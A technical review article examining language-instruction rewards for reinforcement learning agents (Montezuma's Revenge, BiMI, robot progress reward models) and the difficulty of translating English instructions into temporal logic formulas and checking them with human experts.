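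Weights still allow trade-offs. Suppose the expert wants to minimize the chance of a fall first, and to compare how often policies reach the door only when they are equally safe. With a reward of 1 for the door and a penalty of 1,000 for a fall, a policy that reaches the door 90% of the time and falls once in 100,000 runs scores 0.89. A policy that never falls and reaches the door 80% of the time scores 0.80, although the expert prefers it. With a larger penalty, the same problem occurs at smaller fall probabilities. Subramani and colleagues prove that when two quantities can vary continuously and one has strict priority, no assignment of single numbers to policies can represent the ranking. The expert has to keep "never fall" and "reach the door" as separate objectives and specify which comes first.

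## Whether credit for partly followed instructions helps or misleads

A reward can rank every policy correctly and still be too sparse to learn from, so designers often give credit for partial success. Learned reward models do this automatically because their scores are graded.

Partial success can mean that Joe has finished two of the five forum instructions, or that he has done something that only resembles an instruction, such as falling onto the conveyor belt instead of climbing down to it. Experiments since 2023 suggest that rewarding finished steps often helps, while rewarding actions that only resemble them can stop an agent from learning the task at all.

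### Three rooms and three simulated rewards

Sukai Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of reward in three rooms of the game. Room A2 has the key and the ladder. In A1, Joe has to wait for laser gates to switch off on his way to a gem. In B3, he jumps between ropes, dodges a skull and grabs a torch.

The baseline agent used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Other agents also received an instruction reward. Each version trained with ten random seeds in each room, for up to 20 million frames per run.

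To separate partial matching from other faults, the researchers simulated a reward model. Their program compared the agent's actions and states with target trajectories for each sentence, and paid by one of three rules:

- **Full match:** 1 for a sentence when both the actions and the states match, with the sentences in the right order.
- **Partial match:** the same, but also 0.5 when only the actions or only the states match.
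- **Order ignored:** payment for sentences in any order, including partial matches.

Under every rule, a run that follows all the instructions earns more than one that follows only some, so the best policy is still the intended one.

They also tested a real reward model. This was their classifier, trained on 5,000 of Goyal and colleagues' clips and on sentences with swapped phrases. Its precision was 66.67%, so a third of the matches it reported were wrong, and it recognised 80% of the true matches. Without the swapped sentences, its precision was 50% and it recognised 40% of the true matches. These round percentages suggest that the test set was small.

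The learning score in the table is the number of wins divided by the number of training episodes. A run stops at 1,500 wins, so an agent that needs 3,000 episodes to get there scores 0.5.

| Reward added to the exploration bonus | A1 | A2 | B3 | Average | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.550 | 100% |
| Full match | 0.433 | 0.571 | 0.821 | 0.608 | 100% |
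| Partial match | 0.225 | 0.165 | 0.161 | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Order ignored | 0.152 | 0 | 0 | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Real model | 0.174 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.069 | 16.7% |

On average, partial credit cut the learning score by two thirds. The real model scored even lower, but it also made outright mistakes, so the simulated rules are better evidence of what partial matching does.

### Why the rooms differ

In A1, full-match rewards more than doubled the score. The forum's advice for that room is mostly to wait patiently for the gates, and a bonus for unfamiliar states gives Joe little reason to stand still. The paper reports a p-value of 0.99 for this improvement, which makes sense only if the test was for a decrease in score.

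With partial credit in A1, half the runs never reached the goal. If those runs count as 0, the other half averaged 0.45, about the same as with full-match rewards and more than twice the baseline. In B3, every run with partial credit reached the goal, but the score fell from 0.817 to 0.161.

In A2, even the full-match rewards slowed learning, with a statistically significant drop from 0.633 to 0.571. The instruction rewards steered the agent away from the shortcut off the cliff and from many other good routes.

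The learning score counts wins, so an agent that ignores the first instruction and jumps gets full marks. The experiment therefore tests instructions as hints about how to reach a goal, not as requirements.

Ignoring the order of the instructions failed in A2 because Joe starts close to the door on the left, and the last instruction ends with walking through it. Agents kept heading for that door to collect its reward, although they had no key. No run learned to leave the room within 20 million frames, even though following the other instructions too would have earned more reward.

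The researchers also tried less detailed instructions. Leaving out intermediate steps made no significant difference, presumably because the agent could fill the gaps by exploring. Leaving out all information about actions, so that "climb down the ladder" became something like "to the ladder", made learning slower and less consistent.

### The convergence theorem

The same paper offers a theorem to explain the slowdown. It concerns actor-critic learning, in which one network estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, and another adjusts the policy π(a|s) to favour actions with high values. Let G_G be the average total reward of acceptable policies and G_L that of policies that match the instruction only partly. The theorem gives the policy's update as

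∇(Qπ) = c · G_L · ∇π(a|s) + (G_G − G_L) · P · ∇π(a|s)

where P is the probability that the current policy is acceptable, and c is the probability that it is either acceptable or partly matching. Sukai Huang and colleagues call the second term the target direction and the first a deviation from it. More reward for partial matches makes the first term larger and the second smaller, so they conclude that learning slows down.

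But both terms multiply the same gradient, ∇π(a|s), so they point in the same direction and nothing deviates. Suppose P is 0.1, c is 0.4 and G_G is 1:

| G_L | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.34 |

Raising the reward for partial matches makes the whole step larger.

The deeper problem comes earlier in the proof, which replaces Q(s, a) with the average reward over all policies. That average is the same for every state and action, so it can't favour one action over another. Because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, the average update is then

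Σ Q ∇π(a|s) = Q ∇ Σ π(a|s) = Q ∇1 = 0

with the sums taken over actions. On this account, an agent would learn nothing on average, with or without false rewards.

The intuition survives if the value depends on the action. Suppose Joe can walk left to the locked door for a false reward f, or go down towards the key. With his current skill, he completes the rest of the task with probability q and earns 1. If he goes down with probability p, a standard policy update changes his preference for going down in proportion to

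p(1 − p)(q − f)

Without the false reward, this is always positive, though tiny while q is small. With f at 0.1 and q at 0.01, it is negative. Joe learns to go left, so he practises the other route less and q has little chance to rise. If the designer instead gives f for reaching the ladder, which is on the way to the key, the last bracket becomes q + f and learning speeds up. Partial credit can therefore help or harm, depending on where it leads.

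Sukai Huang and colleagues later dropped the theorem. Their 2024 follow-up, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, includes a version of the proof in an appendix, headed "deprecated" because a reviewer had found it problematic.

The replacement uses a 2021 result by Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan about heuristics, which are estimates h(s) of the reward still to come from state s. Bad estimates bias what the agent learns. If the estimates are suitably pessimistic, a discounted sum of V* − h along the best policy's trajectories bounds this bias, where V* is the true value under the best policy. If some estimates are too high, a second term appears, and it can grow because the agent seeks out the overestimated states.

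This is a better account of how false rewards trap an agent, but it doesn't establish the paper's claim that missed rewards leave the bound unchanged. Missing a reward lowers h, which increases V* − h and loosens the bound. The argument shows that the harm from missed rewards is limited, but not that it is always smaller than the harm from false ones. The researchers also acknowledge a gap in extending the theory to reward models that depend on history.

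### Reversed, negated, reordered and cut short

The follow-up also moved from simulated rewards to pretrained vision-language models. Sukai Huang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, CLIP, for *Montezuma's Revenge*, Crafter and Minigrid, a grid world in which the agent must touch objects in a given order. They used about 300 training pairs for *Montezuma's Revenge* and 80,000 for each of the other two. Both reward models, the single-frame version of PixL2R and the ELLM variant, used cosine similarity.

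They then took matching pairs of trajectories and instructions, and spoiled them in four ways:

- They played the frames backwards.
- They negated the instruction, as in "do not climb down the ladder".
- They joined two pairs and swapped the order of the parts in either the trajectory or the instruction.
- They joined two pairs and cut off half of the trajectory or half of the instruction.

The spoiled pairs still got high similarity scores, even though the training data had included similar pairs as mismatches. The test that removes the second half of the instruction is unfair, because a trajectory that goes down the ladder and along the belt still satisfies the remaining half, ◇ladder. A high score is correct in that case.

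In Crafter, the ELLM variant had a reported precision of 98% on test data, yet agents trained with it did badly. (The F1 score in the same row, 0.85, would imply a precision nearer 76%.) Sukai Huang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to situations unlike the training data. Base rates probably matter too. Suppose a detector recognises 97% of correct trajectories and wrongly accepts 1% of the others. On a balanced test set, 99% of the matches it reports are real. But if a beginner follows the instruction in only one of every 1,000 stretches of play, only about 9% are.

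The reward scheme made this worse. At each step, the original models give the similarity score as reward, up to a total of 2 for each sentence, and then move on to the next sentence. A score of 0.4 at every step reaches that limit in five steps, so an agent can get credit for completing an instruction by doing something similar for long enough. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents collected rewards for falling off cliffs.

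### False positives against false negatives

A false positive reward is given for a trajectory that doesn't fulfil the instruction, and a false negative is a missing reward for one that does. To compare their effects, Sukai Huang, Liu and colleagues gave agents a simulated reward based on perfect knowledge of the subgoals, then altered it in two ways. One version removed x% of the rewarded subgoals to create false negatives. The other kept them all but added a one-off reward of 0.1 at places covering x% of the map to create false positives. The false positives lowered the final score more.

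The two percentages represent different amounts of noise. Removing 10% of the 97 subgoal instructions written for *Montezuma's Revenge* takes away about ten rewards, while adding false rewards to 10% of a map with 10,000 places would add a thousand. The test shows that many small false rewards can do more harm than a few missing ones, which is probably the realistic case for a learned model. It doesn't show whether a single false reward does more harm than a single missing one.

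Their second argument is that an agent with only the exploration bonus misses every instruction reward, which is the extreme case of false negatives. In the three-room experiment, that agent averaged 0.550, compared with 0.183 for partial credit. The follow-up reports figures identical to those from 2023, so they are not a replication. It describes the partial-match rule differently, as a small reward for coming within a certain distance of the target.

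### A reward that pays once

The proposed remedy is BiMI, short for "binary mutual information". For a trajectory τ and an instruction l, the reward is

r(τ, l) = max(1[p(l|τ) ≥ q̂] − p(l), 0)

The part in square brackets is 1 if the model's similarity score p(l|τ) reaches the threshold q̂ and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term, p(l), is the share of steps in the previous round of play at which the model classified the instruction as fulfilled. If the model classifies "climb down the ladder" as fulfilled at 2% of steps and "jump" at 60%, the rewards are 0.98 and 0.40. The reward for "jump" is lower because such frequent detections carry little information. The agent gets each reward once, and the program then moves on to the next instruction.

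The researchers set the threshold from the scores of correct pairs and say that at least 90% of those pairs will pass. But their pseudocode sets it at the 90th percentile of those scores, which only about a tenth of the pairs would pass. Their reward models recognised more than 94% of correct pairs, so the actual program presumably used a lower threshold.

The table shows the results. A higher score means that the agent completes more subtasks more reliably, but the three settings use different scales.

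| Reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| PixL2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| PixL2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| PixL2R with bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| PixL2R with BiMI and bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM variant | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM variant with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
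| ELLM variant with bonus | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| ELLM variant with BiMI and bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Without BiMI, adding instruction rewards to PPO lowered the score in all three settings. BiMI improved both models in *Montezuma's Revenge* and Minigrid. The paper's headline gains of 67% for PixL2R and 22% for the ELLM variant are averages over the three settings, and most of each gain comes from Minigrid.

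The exploration bonus alone is a harder baseline to beat. Combining BiMI with the bonus beat it by more than half in *Montezuma's Revenge*, although no agent came close to finishing the game. In Minigrid the combination was ahead by less than the variation between runs. In Crafter it was far behind the bonus alone, and even plain PPO did better than the combination.

BiMI's subtracted term is a problem in Crafter because it penalises the agent for drinking repeatedly, which the agent must do to survive. The yes-or-no test alone raised both models' scores slightly. The fixed list of instructions for reaching a diamond was also a poor guide, since it didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks.

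### Where partial credit pays off

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* also contains an argument for partial credit. An agent that never reaches a reward changes its policy more or less at random, and a random walk takes about D² steps to cover a distance D. If an expert divides the route into five equal legs and rewards the agent at a landmark at the end of each, the total falls to about 5 × (D/5)² = D²/5 steps. A distance of 100 then takes about 2,000 steps instead of 10,000. This assumes that the landmarks lie on the way and that the agent is rewarded for actually reaching them.

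The experiment in room A2 supports this. PPO without the exploration bonus never got out of the room. With full-match rewards for each sentence, it got out in every run and scored 0.287. PPO with the exploration bonus and no instructions still did more than twice as well. Instruction rewards can therefore help an agent that explores badly but slow down one that explores well. Sukai Huang and colleagues suspect that earlier methods appeared successful because they were compared with weak agents.

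They concede that exploration can cause harm in dangerous real environments, where a flawed guide may be better than trying everything, and that it may add little in tasks that consist of repeated actions. They also concede that false rewards may matter less when the agent has few actions to choose from, as in the simplified Crafter that Du and colleagues used. In 2024 they added that their long tasks with very rare rewards may exaggerate the harm from false rewards, and that conservative credit for partly correct trajectories can help exploration.

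The best evidence for graded credit comes from robotics. *RoboReward* compared three learned rewards on simulated robot-arm tasks: success or failure, a continuous progress score, and a progress score from 1 to 5. Robots trained with either progress score did nearly as well as those trained with the simulator's true reward, while those trained with the learned success-or-failure reward did significantly worse. The comparison covered three tasks with three seeds each.

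The 1-to-5 score also worked on a real arm. Over 20 trials per task, the success rates were:

| Source of reward | Move a toy onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward explicitly gives credit for near misses, so a robot can score 3 for good progress that violates a major requirement. This is safer than the partial credit in *Montezuma's Revenge* for three reasons. The robot gets one score at the end of the episode, so it can't collect credit step after step. It starts from a policy trained on demonstrations, so it already succeeds occasionally. A robot that has picked up the toy is also on the way to success, unlike Joe when he reaches a locked door without the key.

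The developers also trained the model on near misses, which they made by pairing videos of successful attempts with different instructions and by cutting videos short. For example, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to put it on a shelf. Without these examples, the average error of the smaller of their two models rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

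### Do newer models still miss order and unfinished steps?

Progress models still had trouble with order in tests from 2026. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 24 robot tasks in which the current image doesn't show how far the robot has got. The models' estimates were off by 16 to 31 points on a scale from 0 to 100, even though some models could use the whole history. In one episode, the estimate was already 78% when the robot had put the first of three tubes into a rack. In another, the estimate stayed about the same while the robot pressed a button eight times.

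When the researchers told the models which step was under way, the errors fell by 77% to 82%, to between 3.4 and 6.7 points. They conclude that the models can estimate progress given the right context. But that context already supplies much of the answer. The episodes average 4.6 steps, so a program that ignored the video and always answered "halfway through the current step" would be off by only about 5 points.

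In the paper's own system, one vision-language model identifies the current step and another checks when it is finished, while the progress model scores only that step. This reduced the error of one progress model, Robometer, from 25.4 to 9.3 points. The two added models keep track of the current step, roughly as an automaton's state tracks progress through a formula.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues also cut some videos short, so that they showed the robot completing only part of the instruction. TOPReward's estimates were off by 50 points and Robometer's by 33, compared with 7 for the new system. This part of the study used only 15 altered episodes across three kinds of change.

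*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, using 1,117 videos of real robots labelled with what had been achieved at each moment. The labels withdrew credit when the robot undid a step. The study tested whether 27 evaluators, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, could tell when progress rose or fell. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best balance between detecting rises and detecting falls when it compared pairs of images, but it detected only 36% of the falls.

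Mistakes about objects, destinations and prerequisites were the hardest to detect. General-purpose models often flagged when a robot dropped something, but a misplaced object barely raised their chance of reporting a setback. Specialised models did better, yet none caught more than half of these errors. Liang and colleagues point out that a wrong placement looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the destination against the instruction.

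In *CriticHack* (2026), Robometer scored 3,584 attempts to open a drawer and could identify the type of task without identifying the correct drawer. An unrelated instruction made its scores collapse, but changing the instruction to name the other drawer raised the scores of robots that had opened the drawer originally requested.

Negation has had less attention. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) tested negated instructions on robot policies, not on reward models. Compared with its results on the original instructions, one fine-tuned policy succeeded much less often in one task and about as often in another. Policies also have trouble with order. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), a robot trained to put an apple and then a banana on a tray often kept to that order after being told to reverse it.

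Plain judgments of success also tend to be too generous. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 77% balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50%), and the models tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a detector that wrongly accepted 26.1% of failed clips in a simulated task. A better-worded instruction reduced this to zero, but the detector then recognised only 68.8% of the successes. BiMI is designed to make a similar trade-off.

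Models that give poor feedback at each step can still rank finished attempts. In tests by Liang and colleagues, the attempt with the highest final score from GPT-6.1 Sol was the most complete attempt at the task at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would be right less than half the time. Such a model could select training data or give one reward per attempt, as RoboReward does. Rewarding an agent at every step is riskier, because the agent can learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

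## Whether the formula says what the expert meant

Negation and order, which reward models handle poorly, are easy to write in LTL. But a formula is useful only if it means the same as the expert's sentence and the agent's detectors supply the right labels for it. Either condition can fail even when the formula looks correct.

### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose the expert says, "Go down the ladder, then take the key, and never touch the skull." A common way to translate this has four steps:

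1. Find the phrases that name events: "go down the ladder", "take the key" and "touch the skull".
2. Replace them with symbols: "a, then b, and never c".
3. Translate the pattern: ◇(a ∧ ◇b) ∧ □¬c.
4. Put the names back: ◇(ladder ∧ ◇key) ∧ □¬skull.

Because of the symbols, the third step doesn't depend on the subject. "Visit the bank, then the post office, and never enter the car park" has the same pattern, so a program that can translate one sentence can translate the other. NL2TL, a 2023 system, uses a language model trained on sentences in this symbolic form. In nl2spec, also from 2023, a language model translates a sentence piece by piece, and the user then inspects each piece and the complete formula.

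Mistakes in the first and last steps are usually about names. Joe's room has three ladders, so "the ladder" could refer to any of three propositions. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) used a hand-written rule that turns a phrase such as "street 5" into the proposition street_5. The rule found every proposition it needed in 98.2% of the test instructions, and typos and inconsistent names caused the misses. Every place and object in those instructions had a number, which made them much easier to identify than "the next ladder".

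### Words with two translations

The third step is harder, because common English words can stand for more than one pattern. Each sentence below has two reasonable translations, and the run in the last column satisfies only one of them:

| Sentence | First reading | Second reading | Run that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key **and** go through the door | ◇key ∧ ◇door | ◇(key ∧ ◇door) | door, key: only the first accepts it |
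| **After** taking the key, return to the start | □(key → ○start) | □(key → ◇start) | key, rope, start: only the second accepts it |
| Wait **until** the gates switch off | wait U off | (wait U off) ∨ □wait | Joe waits and the gates never switch off: only the second accepts it |
| Don't jump **unless** the skull is near | □(jump → near) | (¬jump U near) ∨ □¬jump | the skull comes near and leaves, then Joe jumps: only the second accepts it |

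In the last row, the first reading requires checking where the skull is at every jump, while the second lifts the ban permanently once the skull has been near. Most people would want the first reading here, but the second is probably right for "don't open the box unless I call you", which has the same form.

"Until" has a third reading, in which Joe also has to stop waiting when the gates switch off. Neither formula in the table requires this. If the expert means it, the formula is wait U (off ∧ ¬wait).

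The same problem occurs in engineering requirements. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) uses a real requirement for an autopilot that has to pull up after "exceeding sensor limits". The phrase could mean *upon* exceeding them, so that only the first time counts, or *whenever* the aircraft exceeds them. If the reading is over the limit for two steps in a row and the autopilot pulls up only after the first step, it meets the "upon" version but violates the "whenever" version.

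A better language model can't settle these cases from the sentence alone. It can guess what people usually mean, or it can ask.

### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

Translation programs used to be prone to output that wasn't a formula at all, with a missing bracket or an operator in the wrong place. Designers can now rule this out. One way is to let a language model choose only symbols that the grammar allows at each point. Schön and colleagues go further and don't generate text. Their translator is a classifier, which reads an instruction and picks answers to fixed questions. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", four questions are enough:

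- Does the robot have to visit a place? Yes.
- Which one? street_5.
- Does it have to avoid a place? Yes.
- Which one? parking_lot_2.

An ordinary program then assembles ◇street_5 ∧ □¬parking_lot_2. If an instruction is too complicated for a fixed list of questions, a second version of the translator builds the formula from the outside in, asking at each gap which symbol belongs there. For example, an order to avoid parking lot 2 from any visit to street 5 until the robot gets to house 4 becomes

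□(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4))

in five rounds. The first picks □ and the second →. The third picks street_5 and U, the fourth ¬ and house_4, and the last parking_lot_2.

Every output is a valid formula. To find out how many were also correct, Schön and colleagues used software that tests whether two formulas accept exactly the same sequences. The table gives the percentage of translations equivalent to the benchmark's own formula:

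| Translator | Robot with numbered places | Unfamiliar patterns | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions or gaps | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Best small language model with extra training | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |

On unfamiliar patterns, a third of the new translator's formulas were valid LTL with the wrong meaning. Even the two large models, which run in data centres, got about a quarter wrong. The new translator's main advantage is its small size. It has 421 million parameters and translates an instruction in about a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, or in about seven seconds when it has to fill gaps, so a robot underground with no connection could use it.

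Schön and colleagues also separate two causes of error. A translator's accuracy is the probability that it can express the intended formula, multiplied by its accuracy on the formulas it can express. For the robot with numbered places, the questions could express 674 of the 678 reference formulas (99.4%), so almost all of the translator's mistakes were wrong answers to the questions, and adding more questions would hardly help. Adding generated training examples, however, raised accuracy on the unfamiliar patterns from 44.1% to 66.3%.

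The mine rover result is probably too favourable, because the researchers built the test commands from the same eleven families of patterns as the questions, and a language model reworded them. Schön and colleagues say that human-written instructions are scarce, so nobody knows how well the method would work on an expert's own phrasing.

These scores also depend on treating a single formula as correct for each sentence. If the benchmark's formula for an "until" sentence requires the awaited event to happen, a translator that chooses the weaker reading, in which it may never happen, is marked wrong even if many speakers would agree with that reading. Some of the errors in the table may therefore be disagreements about what the English sentences mean.

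Translating a sentence back into a formula is one way to check its meaning automatically. For their training data, Schön and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 reword sentences whose formulas they knew. In a separate call, the model turned each new wording into a formula, and the researchers kept the wording only if this formula was equivalent to the original. Of 7,780 rewordings, 7,488 passed. This check catches many slips, but it misses errors that the model repeats in both steps, such as the same misreading of "unless".

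### When one more sentence is added

The CoPE benchmark of Cassie Huang and colleagues tests the full process of turning English into a plan. A model either writes the plan itself or describes the problem in a formal language so that a solver can find the plan. The formal languages are PDDL, PDDL3, LTL, and code for an SMT solver, which finds values that satisfy a set of logical and numerical conditions.

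Across four main models, adding one sentence with a constraint often halved the share of correct plans. The strongest model, Gemini-3-Flash, lost around 30%. Results were consistently worse with PDDL3, which was designed for constraints, than with plain PDDL. This was because the models made more syntax errors in PDDL3, perhaps having seen less of it in training. When the models had up to three chances to fix their syntax, most of the remaining mistakes were in the meaning.

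Other tests used harder problems. With 50 blocks on the table, constraints cut the performance of the better DeepSeek models by more than half. In another version, the researchers replaced every name with a nonsense word. Models that wrote formal descriptions had performed well with nonsense words when there was no constraint, but with a constraint they lost at least two thirds of their performance. The four-step method may have the same problem, because it replaces names on purpose. Familiar words may help a general-purpose model work out what a constraint means, although a model trained on symbols should depend on them less.

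CoPE gives only limited evidence about LTL. Cassie Huang and colleagues used LTL only for the task of finding a coin in a house. The models had to write formulas for the rooms and the possible moves as well as for the constraint, and an error in any of these formulas could make a plan fail. State constraints were harder than action constraints for Gemini-3-Flash and the DeepSeek models.

A correct plan doesn't prove that the formula was right, either. If the instruction is to visit the corridor before the pantry, and the shortest route to the coin goes through the corridor first anyway, a model that leaves out the constraint will still get a correct plan. The researchers looked for such lucky successes in 20 samples, found none, and concluded that the rate is negligible. But finding none in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

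*LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) goes in the opposite direction, from formulas to English. Its program adds temporal constraints to a planning problem in PDDL3, checks that a solution still exists, and uses templates to turn the constraints into English. The models being tested must then produce the shortest valid plan. In one example, an agent in a small building has to reach a red ball. This takes 4 actions without constraints, but 14 if a green door must stay locked, the agent must visit room 1, and a purple box must be in room 3 during that visit or later.

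The models did much worse as the number of constraints grew. OpenAI's o3 found the shortest plan for these shares of problems in the blocks domain:

| Constraints | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest plan found | 76% | 30% | 26% | 10% | 0% |

Much newer models exist, so these numbers are weak evidence of what is possible now. They also measure planning more than understanding. In the example with the red ball, o3's plan failed because it had the agent try to pick up a box it wasn't facing. Only DeepSeek R1's plan failed because the model ignored a constraint. The template English is also unusually explicit. One sentence requires a condition to hold "at s or at some state after s", which removes the ambiguity that makes "after" difficult in ordinary speech.

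Still, the benchmark gives a reason to translate. An ordinary planner had already solved every problem from its PDDL3 version, and the benchmark's program generated and checked problems about ten times as fast as the models solved them. If the formula is right, finding a plan no longer depends on the language model. In CoPE, however, models that planned directly did better overall than models that wrote formal descriptions, because describing a whole world correctly is difficult too.

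### Can people check the formula?

If translators make mistakes, the expert has to catch them, and the case for constraints relies heavily on people being able to read a formula. Several experiments have tested whether they can.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their study after a research talk about LTL and robots. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They gave translation questions about coloured lights to 57 students in a logic course and to 29 researchers who had used LTL before. Later, 11 more students answered similar questions about a locomotive while explaining their reasoning aloud. These are the shares of wrong answers:

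| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always" (□). For example, to say that y must hold permanently once x has happened, people wrote □(x → y) instead of □(x → □y). The shorter formula requires y only at the moments when x is true. When reading formulas, half of the first group of students and 9 of the 11 in the last group wrongly thought that "until" allows its second part never to happen.

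Operator names also caused trouble. The students' software called the "next" operator "after", which is easy to read in the second sense given in the table above. Greenman and colleagues renamed it "next_state" for the last group, and their data suggest that this helped.

The study contains a slip of this kind. It describes one common wrong answer, (□red) U ¬red, as impossible to satisfy. But any run that starts with the red light off satisfies it, because the right-hand side is then true immediately.

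To check a formula, the expert has to read it correctly and also judge whether *every* run it allows would be acceptable. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this judgement in 62 people, some of them experts in formal methods. Participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification in signal temporal logic, the variant of LTL for measured quantities. They had to say whether an agent that met the specification would always win, could lose, or would have no possible plan.

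People checking specifications were right 45% of the time, when guessing would give about 33%. They tended to approve, so they were usually right when the specification guaranteed a win and usually wrong when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

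Participants saw a mixture of formulas, indented English versions and decision trees. The format made no significant difference to their accuracy, although they preferred the English. This counts against having a program explain the formula in words and asking the expert to confirm it.

In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people think harder. Before approving a specification, participants in two of the three groups had to draw three runs that satisfied it and won the game. Before rejecting one, they had to draw a run that satisfied it and lost. One of these groups also got feedback from a program that checked whether each run met the specification. Among the 55 participants, the control group was right 62% of the time, those who drew runs without feedback 66% and those with feedback 67%, but the differences were not significant. The overall score of 65%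 isn't clearly an improvement on the earlier study, because there were only two possible answers this time and guessing would give 50%.

These tasks are harder than checking a typical instruction such as "¬fork U plate". The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols in the first study and 43 to 97 in the second, and participants also had to reason about the map. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called their temporal logic methods interpretable, and none had tested this claim on people. Readability is one of the main arguments for using formulas, but the evidence supports it only for short formulas.

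### Showing examples instead of formulas

People do better when they don't have to read the formula at all. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK, which works like this:

1. A language model, or another source, supplies about four candidate formulas for the user's sentence.
2. A program finds concrete examples that some candidates accept and others reject. For LTL, the examples are runs.
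3. The user accepts or rejects each example. The program drops a candidate after two answers that count against it.
4. The process ends when one candidate with enough support is left, or none.

The same method can settle the ambiguous words in the table. To find out what the expert means by "unless", a program can show the expert a run in which Joe jumps after the skull has gone and ask whether that is allowed.

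The clearest published numbers are for regular expressions, which are formulas for patterns in text, such as valid dates. Fifty people in each group either chose from a list of candidates or judged examples without seeing the list:

| Problem | Chose from the list | Judged examples |
|---|---|---|
| Words with *b* in every even position | 22% | 72% |
| Times in 24-hour format | 62% | 84% |
| Dates (no candidate was correct) | 26% | 66% |
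| Variable names | 50% | 58% |

The first three differences are statistically significant. The result for dates matters most for safety, because the method often helped people notice when every candidate was wrong. Thirteen people in the first group said they routinely used regular expressions, and none of them got both the words and the dates right. In the LTL study, Prasad and colleagues report that beginners who judged examples did as well as people trained in the field.

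Working with runs didn't help in the follow-up study of capture the flag, probably because people had to think of the revealing runs themselves, which is the hard part. PICK finds those runs automatically, so the user only has to recognise what they want.

Answering the questions can become a burden, since 16 candidates can require 15 questions if each answer eliminates only one. Mendoza and colleagues choose runs that split the candidates roughly in half, so about four questions are enough. Their system, ARTEMIS, also keeps the runs short by asking about one part of a requirement at a time. Because language models handle English better than formulas, it first has one rewrite each part in restricted English with a fixed translation into logic. On five sets of real requirements, from fields such as aviation and health care, ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as the earlier methods. For requirements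 with more than ten candidates, it reduced the checking effort by a factor of 2.5 on average.

Both methods help only with differences between the candidates. If every candidate omits the skull, no example will be chosen to show that the skull matters, although an attentive user might reject a run because of it.

### When the detector is wrong

Suppose the expert and the program now agree on □¬fall. The formula still needs a detector to report falls. Say the detector raises a false alarm at 5% of steps, independently each time, and Joe plays for 50 steps without falling. The probability that the detector stays silent throughout is

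0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

so the program rejects 92% of perfectly safe runs. One false alarm is enough, because an automaton that has entered its "failed" state never leaves it. If the designer wants to accept 95% of safe runs, the false alarm rate has to be about 0.1% per step. For the 1,200 frames that Sukai Huang and colleagues allow, it has to be about one in 23,000.

"Eventually" has the opposite problem. If the key detector has the same 5% false alarm rate, 92% of 50-step runs in which Joe never touches the key will satisfy ◇key. Rewarding those runs is the same kind of false positive that made agents fall off cliffs.

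Noise also changes which policy is best. A safe run passes the noisy test 36% of the time if it takes 20 steps, but only 7.7% of the time if it takes 50. If Joe gets a reward of 1 for reaching the door without an alarm, the false alarms have exactly the same effect as a discount factor of 0.95, so Joe learns to reach the door in fewer steps.

A detector is more likely to miss a short event than a long one. If it misses 5% of the steps in which Joe is falling, and its errors are independent, it will miss a one-step fall 5% of the time but a three-step fall only about once in 8,000 times.

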